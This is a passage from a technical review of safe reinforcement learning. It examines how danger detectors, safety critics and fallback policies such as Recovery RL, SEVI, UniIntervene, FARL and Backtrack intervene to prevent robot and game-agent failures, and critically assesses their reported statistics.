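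The proportion of correct alarms falls as the agent improves. If only one step in 100,000 is dangerous, as in Pong after the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, the same detector raises about 10,000 false alarms per million steps, and only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. Each false alarm interrupts the task policy, and under HIRL it also penalises a harmless action.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector, and results need to show misses and false alarms separately. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) give a small example in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*. They let agents collide with a moving obstacle in a practice grid and labelled the states up to two steps before each collision as unsafe, without any human judgement. Two versions of their detector reached an accuracy of 0.92, but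 their F1 scores, which combine the share of dangers caught with the share of alarms that are right, were 0.83 and 0.77.

The rate of missed dangers is also hard to measure because examples of danger are scarce. By a standard rule of thumb, a detector that catches all 120 catastrophes in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 2.5% (3/120), at 95% confidence. That is very weak evidence that a Blocker can prevent every catastrophe over millions of frames, as it has to.

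### States that nobody labelled

These figures apply only if the classifier faces the same kinds of states in use as in testing. But the task policy keeps changing, so the states it reaches can change too, which statisticians call *distribution shift*. A novice agent might stay near the start of a game, while a better one reaches places the overseer never saw, and training doesn't determine what the classifier will do there.

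With a Blocker, the shift is likely to make the Blocker's mistakes more common. The agent receives penalties for the dangerous actions that the Blocker recognises, so it learns to stop proposing them. It receives no such penalty for those that the Blocker misses. If one of these also earns reward, as dying did in Road Runner, the agent learns to take it more often.

The results of Prakash and colleagues may include another case. A Blocker trained on 1,000 steps of model-free behaviour caught 96% of the dangerous actions in a held-out test set. Yet the model-free learner with a Blocker had 157 catastrophes in the water grid, only 16% fewer than the 188 it had without one. Prakash and colleagues do not investigate the discrepancy, but acknowledge that a Blocker is hard to train for states the agent has never encountered.

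One remedy is to bring the person back for more rounds of labelling, which help because the new labels cover the states the current policy reaches, as they did for the kart that kept falling off its track. Saunders said in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that if some situations arise only late in training, the person must either watch throughout or return when something new appears. Knowing when to call the person is difficult. Saunders and colleagues point out that an algorithm for requesting oversight must not overlook any new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly as demanding as the Blocker's own task. They did not test repeated rounds. People may also be able to label some dangers before an agent reaches them. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* reports that the ReQueST method could train a model to detect unsafe states from judgements of hypothetical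 behaviour, though the experiments used simulated people.

Lowering the threshold is much easier. In the million-step example, suppose a lower threshold raised the detection rate to 99.9% and the false-alarm rate to 5%. The detector would miss one danger instead of 10, but it would raise 49,950 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms would be correct. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) adjusts the threshold automatically, lowering it after a takeover that came too late so the robot asks for help earlier on the next attempt.

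A lower threshold catches dangers the classifier is unsure about, but it does little about an unfamiliar state that the classifier confidently rates as safe. If the Blocker gave a deadly corner of the screen a danger probability of 0.001, even a threshold of 0.01 would let the agent go there. More labels can correct such an error only if they include that state. SafeDAgger sends only flagged states to the reference driver, so a danger that its detector misses does not enter the new training data, and the next detector may miss it too. To find such errors, a designer would also have to label a sample of the unflagged states.

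## Predicting danger, uncertainty and stalled progress

A detector that judges only the current step warns too late for a system like the simulated puck, which needed 13 steps to stop. Designers can shift the labels earlier by hand, as *ValueFormer* does, but how much warning a robot needs depends on its speed and on what it does next. A *safety critic* learns from recorded accidents how early to warn, using much the same calculation that Q-learning applies to rewards.

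### Passing risk back from a crash

A safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the agent will violate a constraint at some point after taking action a in state s. The constraint might be that a car must not touch a barrier. Let c be 1 in a state that violates the constraint and 0 in any other state. The critic's Bellman equation, which ties each estimate to the one that follows it, is

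Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where γ_risk is a discount factor for risk and E is the average over the possible next states and the actions the current policy might take there. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, used such a critic to reject risky actions, so that the policy had to pick another. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used it to decide when a separate safe policy should take over.

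The factor (1 − c) makes violations *absorbing*, meaning that once the car has crashed, the risk is 1 and later events don't change it. Without this factor, a car stuck against a barrier would add a new violation on every frame. With γ_risk at 0.8, the total could reach 5, so it would no longer be a probability.

Suppose the car is three steps from a barrier and will certainly hit it if it carries on.

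| Steps before the crash | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 + 1 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 + 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 + 1 × 0.8 × 0.64 | 0.512 |

These estimates take several rounds of training to learn. If they all start at zero, the first round raises only the estimate for the crash itself, the second raises the estimate for the step before it, and so on, so nobody has to label the earlier steps as dangerous.

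The estimates also depend on how the agent behaves. If the car steers away from the barrier half the time when it is one step from a crash, the risk two steps from the crash is 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.32 instead of 0.64. The equation therefore averages over the policy's likely actions, whereas Q-learning uses the best one. A critic based on perfect driving would raise the alarm only when even a perfect driver might crash.

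However, the average depends on which policy's behaviour the critic learns from. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that early training data come partly from reckless policies, so a cautious action can look dangerous because a reckless one followed it. They therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already blocking risky actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise trained theirs on the combined behaviour of the task policy and the safe policy, since that is what the robot actually does.

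### How far ahead to look

In Recovery RL, the safe policy takes over when the risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold. One of the simulated tasks used a discount of 0.8 per step and a threshold of 0.3, so a certain crash would trigger a takeover at most five steps in advance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, but 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). That is too late for a puck that needs 13 steps to stop. To trigger the takeover early enough with the same threshold, the discount would have to be about 0.92.

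When Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critic's estimates for the navigation tasks, they found that too high a discount spread the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared a critic of this type with the true safe states of a simple simulated system, and the critic got most of them right, but only with a well-chosen threshold. Across their tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues settled on discounts from 0.5 to 0.85 and thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35. Tuning these values on a physical robot would itself cause violations.

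An alternative is to predict only a fixed number of steps ahead. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the robot's surroundings, used it to simulate the next few steps under the task policy, and added up the predicted chances of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also uses a critic with a fixed horizon, but it adjusts the proposed action until the critic accepts it, rather than handing control to another policy.

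### Recovery RL and the need for failures

If the training data contain no violations, c is always 0, and a critic that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation. That critic would never raise an alarm, so a safety critic needs examples of failure in its training data before it can help prevent failures.

Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these examples on purpose. In the navigation tasks, they repeatedly steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. In two tasks where a simulated gripper had to lift a red block out of a group without toppling the others, they added noise to the controls near the blocks. The datasets held between 6,000 and 20,000 transitions, of which 2% to 17% showed violations. The critic and the safe policy trained on these data first and kept learning once the task policy started to explore.

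The researchers compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and five earlier safe-learning methods, most of which used the same critic to train a single policy for both safety and the task. Their measure was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

counted over the whole of training. In six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move its tool to a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, the ratio was about 3 times as high, over three runs per method.

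The ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. A method with 99 successes and no violations scores 100, and a single violation would cut that to 50. The researchers also tuned the risk discount and threshold for Recovery RL, then reused those values for the other methods, although they tuned those methods' penalty weights separately. The separate counts of successes and violations are more reassuring. Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every simulated task, usually with at least as many successes as the others.

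Pretraining on failures made a large difference. In the block-lifting task, performance fell sharply when the critic and safe policy started untrained, but much less when they were pretrained and not updated afterwards. A dataset of 1,000 transitions was enough for good results. It contained only about 18 violations, if their share was the same as in the full set of 20,000 transitions.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened, which Hilleli and El-Yaniv did not report for their steering agent. The safe policy was already in control in 83% to 86% of violations in the simulated maze and at least 95% in the simpler block-lifting task. In those cases, the critic had detected the danger, though possibly too late for any policy to escape it. On the surgical robot the figure was 0%, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time. The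 robot's critic worked from camera images, while those in the maze and the block-lifting task received positions, which may explain part of the difference. In an image-based version of the maze, the safe policy was in control in 58% to 72% of violations.

Li and colleagues tested whether simulating the next few steps works better than Recovery RL's critic by swapping one for the other and keeping the rest of their system the same.

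| Simulated task | Failures with short-horizon model | Failures with Recovery RL's critic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 32% |
| Hit a ball into a goal | 879 | 1,687 | 92% |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 25% |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 14% |

The counts are the average number of failed episodes over a million training steps. The advantage is clearest for the rolling ball, but in the vase task it is much smaller than the variation between runs. The model also needs its own failure data, 20,000 to 200,000 transitions per simulated task. For the three physical tasks, Li and colleagues had a person steer the robot into likely failures for 10 to 20 minutes per task. Causing failures deliberately is manageable when they leave a puck in the wrong place, but less so when they break the robot.

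### Stepping in when the critic lacks evidence

A critic, like the Blocker in Road Runner, can miss a danger that doesn't resemble its training data. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a critic that also estimates how much evidence supports its prediction. The safe policy takes over if the predicted risk is high or there is little evidence.

An ordinary critic has one output, while SEVI's has four: m, ν, α and β. The value m is the best guess at the risk, on a scale that a fixed function σ converts into a probability. The value ν represents the amount of evidence behind that guess, and α and β describe how noisy the training targets are. From a single pass through the network, SEVI computes

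risk = σ(m)
uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

A critic might assign two actions the same low risk, 0.2, with α = 3 and β = 1 for both. The first resembles many training examples and has ν = 10, so its uncertainty is 1/(10 × 2) = 0.05. The second is unfamiliar and has ν = 0.5, so its uncertainty is 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1. SEVI's physical task used thresholds of 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so the first action would go ahead and the second would trigger a takeover. If the critic estimated only risk, both actions would go ahead.

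The network also has to learn to output ν. Training moves m towards the Bellman target and penalises errors more heavily when the predicted evidence is high, which discourages overconfidence. But the penalty applies only to transitions in the training data, so training doesn't directly teach the network to predict low evidence for inputs it has never trained on.

Shithil and Liu tested this using failures from a spot where the robot tended to get stuck between two ports. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 of these failures and tested them on 50 others. The uncertainty fell as the amount of training data rose, which supports their interpretation of the uncertainty, at least for this kind of failure.

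The usual ways to estimate uncertainty require more computation than SEVI. An ensemble trains several critics and measures how much they disagree, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one critic repeatedly with random parts switched off. In the physical task, SEVI's critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, dropout took 4.2 and an ensemble of five took 8.2. The robot acted only ten times a second, so all three were fast enough, and SEVI's better detection matters more here than its speed. Under normal conditions, SEVI scored 0.84 and the ensemble 0.79 on the average of two measures, the share of unsafe runs caught and the share of safe runs cleared.

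### SEVI's results

The tests covered two simulated tasks and one physical one. In Block Plucking, a robot removes the middle block from a stack of three while the top block stays supported. In Transport Nut, it carries a square nut to a peg and fits it on. In USB Insertion, a Franka arm plugs a connector into a slot without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas above a motherboard. Each method had five training runs per simulated task and three runs of three hours each on the physical robot.

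SERL and SAC are reinforcement-learning methods without a fallback, and SAC-C adds a penalty for violations. The SQRL-style baseline, named after Srinivasan and colleagues' method, has the same safe policy as SEVI, but its critic estimates only risk. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run, with the final success rate in brackets.

| Method | Block Plucking | Transport Nut | USB Insertion |
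|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 270 (67%) | 450 (52%) | 56 (71%) |
| SAC | 298 (63%) | 467 (49%) | 49 (61%) |
| SAC-C | 281 (71%) | 410 (55%) | 37 (70%) |
| SQRL-style, with safe policy | 220 (75%) | 358 (61%) | 35 (68%) |
| SEVI, risk only | 234 (77%) | 360 (63%) | 32 (66%) |
| SEVI, risk or uncertainty | 154 (81%) | 310 (67%) | 15 (83%) |

Compared with the SQRL-style baseline, SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30% in Block Plucking, 13.4% in Transport Nut and 57.1% in USB Insertion. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs, even with only three runs on the physical robot. The baseline differs from the published version of Recovery RL, but it uses the same safe policy as SEVI, so the comparison isolates the critic's effect better.

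SEVI without the uncertainty signal did about as well as the baseline, so almost all of the improvement seems to come from that signal. But over the three tasks combined, using both signals led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone.

Part of this result may simply come from more frequent takeovers. If the thresholds stay the same, adding a second trigger can only make a takeover more likely for any given action, and a robot that hands over more often may have fewer accidents whatever the reason for the handover. A useful control would lower the risk threshold of the risk-only version until both versions intervened equally often. Shithil and Liu plot intervention rates for only one physical run of SEVI and one of the baseline. They varied both of SEVI's thresholds by 20%, which changed the success rate by less than 9 percentage points,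 but they do not report the effect on unsafe events.

When Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables in USB Insertion, full SEVI correctly cleared 91% of safe runs, while the risk-only version cleared 64%. Adding a trigger cannot reduce false alarms if everything else stays the same, so the two versions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their thresholds. This makes it harder to credit the whole gain to uncertainty. SEVI was designed to handle unfamiliar surroundings, but it still missed 43% of the unsafe runs under these conditions.

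Stopping whenever there is little evidence can interfere with learning, because a better way of doing the task may also be unfamiliar. If the safe policy keeps returning the robot to familiar states, the robot cannot collect the evidence needed to establish that the new way is safe. SEVI's success rates show no sign of this problem, but its task policy started with 50 successful demonstrations, so it may not have needed to explore very far. Stopping could interfere more with learning for an agent that has to discover a solution by itself.

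### Detecting a robot that is getting nowhere

A robot can be safe and still waste hours, for example by nudging a memory module against the edge of its slot. A human supervisor will often step in when a robot stalls like this. *UniIntervene*, by Haoyuan Deng and colleagues, tries to detect such stalls automatically and return the robot to a more promising position.

The system needs a measure of progress, V, which is close to 0 at the start of a task and 1 at the end. A network learns it from recorded episodes. In a successful episode, each step's label is the fraction of the episode that has passed, and in a failed episode every label is 0. A single low value is a poor reason to intervene, because a robot may have to let go of an object before it can grip it properly. UniIntervene therefore adds up recent shortfalls:

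R_t = (1 − V_t) Σ γ_rⁱ (ε − ΔV_{t−i}), for i from 0 to K − 1

ΔV is the change in value over one step, ε is the smallest acceptable gain, K is the number of steps in the window, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. Deng and colleagues set ε to 0.005, K to 8 and γ_r to 0.9. A robot that gained exactly ε per step would need 200 steps to finish.

The weights for eight steps add up to about 5.7. With V at 0.3, the formula gives the following results.

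| Last eight steps | Sum of weighted shortfalls | R |
|---|---|---|
| Value rises by 0.02 per step | −0.085 | −0.060 |
| Same, but the latest step loses 0.05 | −0.015 | −0.011 |
| Value does not change | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Value falls by 0.01 per step | 0.085 | 0.060 |

A second network predicts R, and the function σ converts the prediction into a score between 0 and 1. The safe policy takes over if the score is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when the predicted R is zero or more. The stalled robot therefore triggers a takeover, while the robot with a single setback does not.

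Deng and colleagues do not discuss two consequences of this arithmetic. The factor (1 − V) is meant to make interventions less likely near the end of the task, but it shrinks R without changing its sign, so with exact predictions it would have no effect on a threshold at zero. The scores are also close, at 0.485 for steady progress and 0.505 for a complete stall, so a small prediction error could change the decision. The trigger may work differently in practice, because the paper's appendix also describes a trigger trained on examples of declines, plateaus and sudden drops, without explaining how it relates to the formula.

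Deng and colleagues tested the system on a UR7e robot arm with five tasks. They added it to HIL-SERL, a method in which a person can take over during reinforcement learning and the robot learns from the corrections. Success rates come from 20 evaluation episodes per task. The human intervention rate is the share of training steps under a person's control, measured over three training runs.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, with UniIntervene | Human intervention, HIL-SERL | Human intervention, with UniIntervene |
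|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an eggplant | 90% | 95% | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| Insert a tube | 60% | 70% | 30.2% | 15.8% |
| Insert a memory module | 85% | 95% | 32.3% | 12.1% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 85% | 90% | 30.5% | 10.9% |
| Fold a towel | 85% | 90% | 49.8% | 24.1% |
| Average | 81% | 88% | 34.3% | 14.6% |

The paper reports an 8.6% gain in success, which is the relative increase from 81% to 88%. The absolute gain is 7 percentage points, or seven more successes in 100 episodes, with a difference of one or two episodes in each task. Treating the episodes as independent gives a 95% interval from about −3 to +17 points, so chance could explain the gain. It is also unclear whether the system could still intervene during these evaluation episodes.

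The reduction in human work is more convincing. The intervention rate fell in every task, by 48% to 65%, with an average of 57%. These figures leave out the steps when UniIntervene was in control, so they measure how much work the person did, not how often the task policy needed help. The person also decided when to step in, and may have waited longer when an automatic system was available.

Deng and colleagues also compared their trigger with a version of Li and colleagues' failure-prediction method. That version lowered human intervention to 24.6%, but average success was 77%, below HIL-SERL alone. They attribute the lower success to failures that are hard to see, such as a memory module that is almost in place. The comparison is weak evidence about Li and colleagues' own critic, because Deng and colleagues replaced the simulation of future steps with an image classifier, whose F1 score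 was only 0.33 on the memory-module task.

Detecting a stall is different from detecting danger, because a robot can be dangerous while still making progress. An arm that pushes a module towards its slot with far too much force can make steady progress until something breaks, and the formula would not detect the excess force. UniIntervene leaves such cases to the human operator. False alarms are also possible, since a network that learned progress from faster episodes may mistake a slow but sound approach for a stall.

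## Training the safe policy

Even with a timely alarm from the detector, the car will crash if the safe policy cannot recover. The safe policy has to work in the states where the detector triggers it, and a competent person avoids most of those states. Li and colleagues prove that their fallback helps the task policy improve, but the proof assumes that the safe policy is very likely to choose a safe action in every state. Demonstrations of competent performance give little reason to believe that this assumption holds near a failure.

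### A good driver at the edge of the road

The steering agent's safe policy was a clone of a driver who was trying to avoid accidents. Suppose 50 of her 70,000 recorded frames showed the car about to leave the road, and the clone gave the correct key a probability of only 0.1 in each. This clone would usually drive off the road, but the 50 frames would add less than 0.002 to its average loss (2.3 × 50/70,000). Testing it on other frames from the same recordings would probably not reveal the problem, because emergencies would be just as rare there.

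The clone may learn the wrong action from some of the frames near the edge. Racing drivers use the full width of the road, so the driver may sometimes have steered towards the verge on purpose, at an angle that left her room to turn back. If the task policy reaches the same place at a worse angle, the same key press puts the car on the grass.

Robot arms have a similar problem. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Giving the models twice the usual time to finish long simulated tasks raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, and most failures remained. They point out that such models learn mainly from successful demonstrations, which contain little about what to do after dropping an object. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned one of these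 models on 20 demonstrations per task. It picked up an eggplant in 95% of trials but inserted a memory module in only 10%. They attribute the low insertion rate to missing examples of fine corrections.

Recording more of the same kind of data doesn't necessarily help. The kart kept falling off its track even with more data. Newer systems therefore use recordings of recoveries.

### Recovery demonstrations with a reward

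For SEVI, Shithil and Liu had a person steer the robot by remote control from states close to failure back to safer ones. They recorded 150 of these recoveries for each simulated task and 200 for the physical USB task. The safe policy only has to bring the robot to a state from which the task policy can continue, so it can learn from fewer demonstrations than the whole task would need. They trained it entirely on recordings because practising recoveries on a physical robot risks damage.

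Plain cloning would copy clumsy and skilful recoveries alike. Shithil and Liu instead gave each recorded step the reward

r = −Q_risk(s, a)

where Q_risk is the safety critic's risk estimate. Suppose one recovery passes through risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a more hesitant one through 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with no risk afterwards. With SEVI's discount factor of 0.95, the first earns a total of −0.98 and the second −1.96, so the quicker recovery has the higher value.

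The training algorithm, TD3+BC, balances this value against imitation. In its standard form, it looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over the recordings. Here a is the person's action, Q is the estimated discounted sum of the new rewards, and λ sets how much the value counts. The squared term keeps the policy close to what people did. Without it, training would favour actions that nobody demonstrated and whose estimated values happen to be too high. This is the bias that Double DQN reduces, but it is worse here because the robot never tries the actions and finds out that they fail.

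One weakness is that the detector and the safe policy depend on the same critic. If the critic underestimates the danger of pressing hard on a connector, the detector will not stop the task policy from doing so, and the reward will also favour pressing hard as a way to recover. The reward also omits the critic's uncertainty, even though high uncertainty alone can trigger a takeover. The safe policy could therefore move the robot to a state where the estimated risk is low but based on little evidence, and the detector would keep the task policy suspended there.

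Shithil and Liu used the same safe policy in every version of SEVI with a fallback, so its contribution is hard to judge. They did compare two recovery behaviours on the USB task, backing away from an unintended contact and getting out of a stalled position. With the full detector, the robot had 16 unsafe events with the first behaviour and 15 with the second. They did not test a hand-written retreat.

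### Recovering towards a remembered goal

A low progress score indicates that a robot is stuck, but not where it should go next. UniIntervene gets a destination from a memory of past interventions. Each entry pairs the camera image and robot state at the time of an intervention with a later state from the same episode. Deng and colleagues store an entry only if the later state has a high progress score.

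At a takeover, the system compares the current image and instruction with those in memory, finds the most similar entry and uses its later state as the goal g. The robot is rarely in exactly the same position as before, so it can't simply replay the old movements. Deng and colleagues instead trained a policy by behavioural cloning on the recorded movements from each intervention to its goal. Its loss is

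−Σ log π(aᵢ | o, g, ℓ, a₀, …, aᵢ₋₁)

where o is the current observation, ℓ is the instruction and the a's are successive pieces of the corrective movement. This is the steering clone's loss with a destination added to the input.

To test the memory, Deng and colleagues removed the goal in two tasks, picking up an eggplant and inserting a memory module. Average success fell from 95% to 85%, while the share of steps under human control rose from 11.1% to 16.1%. The trigger's accuracy did not change, so the difference probably comes from worse recoveries. But each task had 20 evaluation episodes, so the drop in success is four episodes out of 40, which could be chance.

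This method is unlikely to work on new kinds of failure. The search always returns the most similar entry in memory, even if none is very similar, and the safe policy then pursues a goal meant for a different problem. Different faults can also produce similar images. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may be less reliable for failures missing from the memory.

### A safe policy that stops learning

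In Failure-Aware RL (FARL), Li and colleagues train the safe policy before the task policy starts to explore, then keep the safe policy fixed. They begin by cloning recoveries from near-failure states. They used 120 scripted recoveries for each simulated task. For each physical task, a person spent about 10 to 20 minutes recording recoveries by remote control.

The cloned policy then improves on the same recordings through an objective that limits how far it can move at each stage:

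min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. The ratio r (not the reward here) is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good action has an old probability of 0.10. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not improve the objective any more.

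Li and colleagues stop training the safe policy at this point because failures are too rare during exploration to provide much data. They report that keeping it fixed made exploration safer. But the task policy keeps changing and may get into kinds of trouble that the recordings do not cover. In Recovery RL, the safe policy continues to learn.

Over a million training steps in simulation, FARL averaged 43.6% fewer failed episodes than the same learner without a fallback. On a physical Franka arm, Li and colleagues ran 50 training episodes per task and report 73.1% fewer failures. They counted failing steps on the arm, so one long failure can count as much as several short ones.

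They also report that FARL raised performance by 11.3% in the physical tasks. That figure matches the average improvement over FARL's own starting scores, as the following table shows.

| Physical task | Average return without fallback | Average return with FARL |
|---|---|---|
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 343 → 369 (+7.5%) | 350 → 364 (+3.9%) |
| Push an object around a moving obstacle | 263 → 308 (+17.4%) | 321 → 385 (+19.6%) |
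| Kick a ball within bounds | 513 → 616 (+20.1%) | 579 → 639 (+10.4%) |
| Average improvement, calculated | +15.0% | +11.3% |

The learner without a fallback improved more, but it started lower. FARL finished ahead in two of the three tasks, but each difference in the final scores is smaller than the standard deviations. The evidence that FARL prevents failures is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps the robot learn the task.

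Li and colleagues also replaced the safe policy with a planner. At each takeover, the planner sampled many action sequences, predicted their results with the same model that served as the detector, discarded the unsafe ones and chose the one with the highest expected return. Failures rose by 11% to 17% in three of the simulated tasks and by 130% in the task with a rolling ball. This is good evidence that the trained policy outperformed the planner in the rolling-ball task, but weaker evidence in the other three, where two of the differences lie within the variation between runs. The comparison does not show that training was necessary, because the simulated recoveries came from a script and Li and colleagues report no test in which that script took over directly.

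### Fallbacks that need no training

The simplest fallback is a controlled stop, which Hilleli and El-Yaniv suggested for a physical car. It needs no recordings and can work for a slow arm in free space. But a stopped robot is still in the state that triggered the alarm. The task policy may propose the same action again, so a person may have to move the robot or restart the episode.

A scripted retreat moves the robot to an earlier position. The script might store the arm's joint angles and, at a takeover, move each joint directly back to its angle from a few seconds earlier. The arm could hit something on the way, because it may never have followed that path.

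Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, avoids this by retracing the arm's path. It stores the arm's actual movements, which can differ from the ones the policy commanded. If the policy commands the arm to move down 1 cm but a table blocks it, reversing the command would raise the arm 1 cm above where it started. Backtrack also reverses the gripper's commands, so on one of the two benchmarks, retreating past a grasp reopens the gripper. The arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, and objects it knocked over stay where they are.

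Landeg and Tambe tested Backtrack on models with frozen parameters. A small network used the model's internal features to estimate how likely the episode was to fail, and a high estimate triggered the retreat. They measured the change in success rate on ten long simulated tasks, with 2,500 episodes per model.

| Model | Success alone | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
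| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30.3% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48.2% |

Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of the five random seeds. On the other two, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST held up, but the gain for π0.5 shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Settings that made π0.5 retreat more readily and for longer lowered its success rate to 1.9 percentage points below that of the model alone.

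### A learned corrector against a scripted retreat

Backtrack's results show that going back and trying again can help, but Landeg and Tambe did not compare this approach with a learned safe policy. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, using a frozen π0.5 on four simulated tasks.

The model chooses its actions partly at random, so a failed episode may succeed on a second try without help. Three runs from the same starting scene gave inconsistent outcomes for 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task. Sheng and colleagues therefore ran each scene with and without the intervention, and repeated the run without it as a placebo. They did this for 972 pairs of episodes per task.

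A planner with access to the simulator's exact state supplied the recovery demonstrations. The researchers replayed each one to check that it could work and that the model usually failed without it, and kept 116. A small network, the corrector, learned to reproduce them by minimising the squared error in the joint angles. At a takeover, the corrector controlled the arm for 40 steps. The scripted retreat also ran for 40 steps, moving the arm towards its position 120 steps earlier.

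The interventions clearly helped in only one task, in which the robot has to hit a block with a hammer. The model by itself succeeded in 54% of episodes on that task.

| Action at a takeover | Change in success (percentage points) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned corrector | +13.5 | 972 |
| Scripted retreat when the arm stalls | +14.9 | 972 |
| Scripted retreat at a fixed time | +15.3 | 972 |
| Pause | less than 2 either way | 324 |
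| Same fixed action in every scene | less than 2 either way | 324 |
| Planner with access to the simulator's state | about −15 | 324 |

With the corrector, 63.5% of the episodes that had failed became successes, compared with 43.2% in the placebo run, so about two-thirds of the corrector's apparent successes would have happened without it. Pausing alone did not work, which suggests that the change of position matters. The planner's result is less certain because the researchers did not save its individual pairs.

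Sheng and colleagues detected no difference between the corrector and the retreats, and a second round of experiments gave the same result. They had decided in advance to call two methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 percentage points of zero. The comparisons did not consistently meet this standard, so the researchers do not claim that the methods are equally good.

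The corrector was also a weak example of a learned safe policy. Its only input was the arm's 14 joint angles, so it couldn't react to where the hammer or the block was. Some of its demonstrations began with a retreat, so it may have just learned to retreat. A corrector with camera images might do better. But the researchers tuned the corrector's settings and not the script's, and the script still did at least as well.

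### What carries over to training

A fallback for a learning agent has different requirements from one for a frozen model. Landeg and Tambe, and Sheng and colleagues, measured how many tasks the robot completed but not how much damage it did. Two fallbacks with the same success rate could differ greatly in how often they hit something. Failed episodes are also acceptable during training if they do no harm, because the robot can start again and learn from them. Saving the current episode therefore matters less than it would for a deployed robot.

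The balance between rescues and disruptions does carry over. If a policy succeeds in a share S of episodes and fails in a share F, a fallback that rescues a share c of the failures and spoils a share b of the successes changes the success rate by

cF − bS

Early in training, the success rate S might be 0.2. A fallback that turns 10% of the failures into successes then adds 8 percentage points, and it would have to turn 40% of the successes into failures to cancel that gain. Once S reaches 0.95, the same fallback adds only half a point, and causing about 0.5% of the successes to fail cancels it. A crude retreat may therefore help early in training but do more harm than good later, unless it also prevents enough damage to justify the interruptions.

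Sheng and colleagues' experimental design would also be useful in training. An experimenter could compare a trained safe policy with a scripted one, using the same detector and learner, and count accidents as well as successes. The main experiments on SEVI, UniIntervene and FARL do not make this comparison. They give good reason to have a fallback, but little evidence that it has to be learned.

### When demonstrations are worth collecting

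A scripted fallback is a reasonable first choice for a slow robot arm that can back away from whatever it is doing. There is more reason to use demonstrations when stopping is itself dangerous. A car that stops in fast traffic may cause an accident, and a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

Demonstrations also make sense when reversing recent actions cannot undo the problem. A car cannot undo a skid by reversing its last few steering commands. In FARL's ball task, moving the arm back does not stop a ball already rolling out of bounds. Landeg and Tambe acknowledge that Backtrack cannot repair irreversible failures and may not help when the robot needs a new way of handling an object. On one of the tasks where Sheng and colleagues found no benefit, the retreat spoiled successful episodes 12.6 percentage points more often than the placebo did. They also warn that a badly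 timed retreat could cause a collision on a physical robot.

Sometimes the robot leaves the scene in a state that takes skill to repair, even though it has not moved anywhere dangerous. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that stacks rings on a peg and leaves one caught on the tip. Retreating would not free the ring, and the next one could not go on. The researchers trained a separate safe policy on human recovery demonstrations, each with an instruction such as "push the stuck ring down", and on the robot's own recoveries that a vision-language model had confirmed as successful. The vision-language model also checks that the scene is ready for another attempt before the task policy resumes.

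Average success on four physical tasks was 77.5% without these recoveries and 87.5% with them. The gain was 15 points each for stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced object blocks the remaining steps, and 5 points for each of two tasks with mahjong tiles. With 20 trials per task, that is eight more successes in 80 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The policies learned by supervised imitation, without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues did not test a scripted retreat, though no retreat could have freed the ring.

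If a script is safe to try, a designer could run it first, record the states from which it fails to recover, and have a person demonstrate recoveries from those states. This would focus the person's time on the states where the robot needs a learned safe policy.

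## When control passes to the safe policy and back

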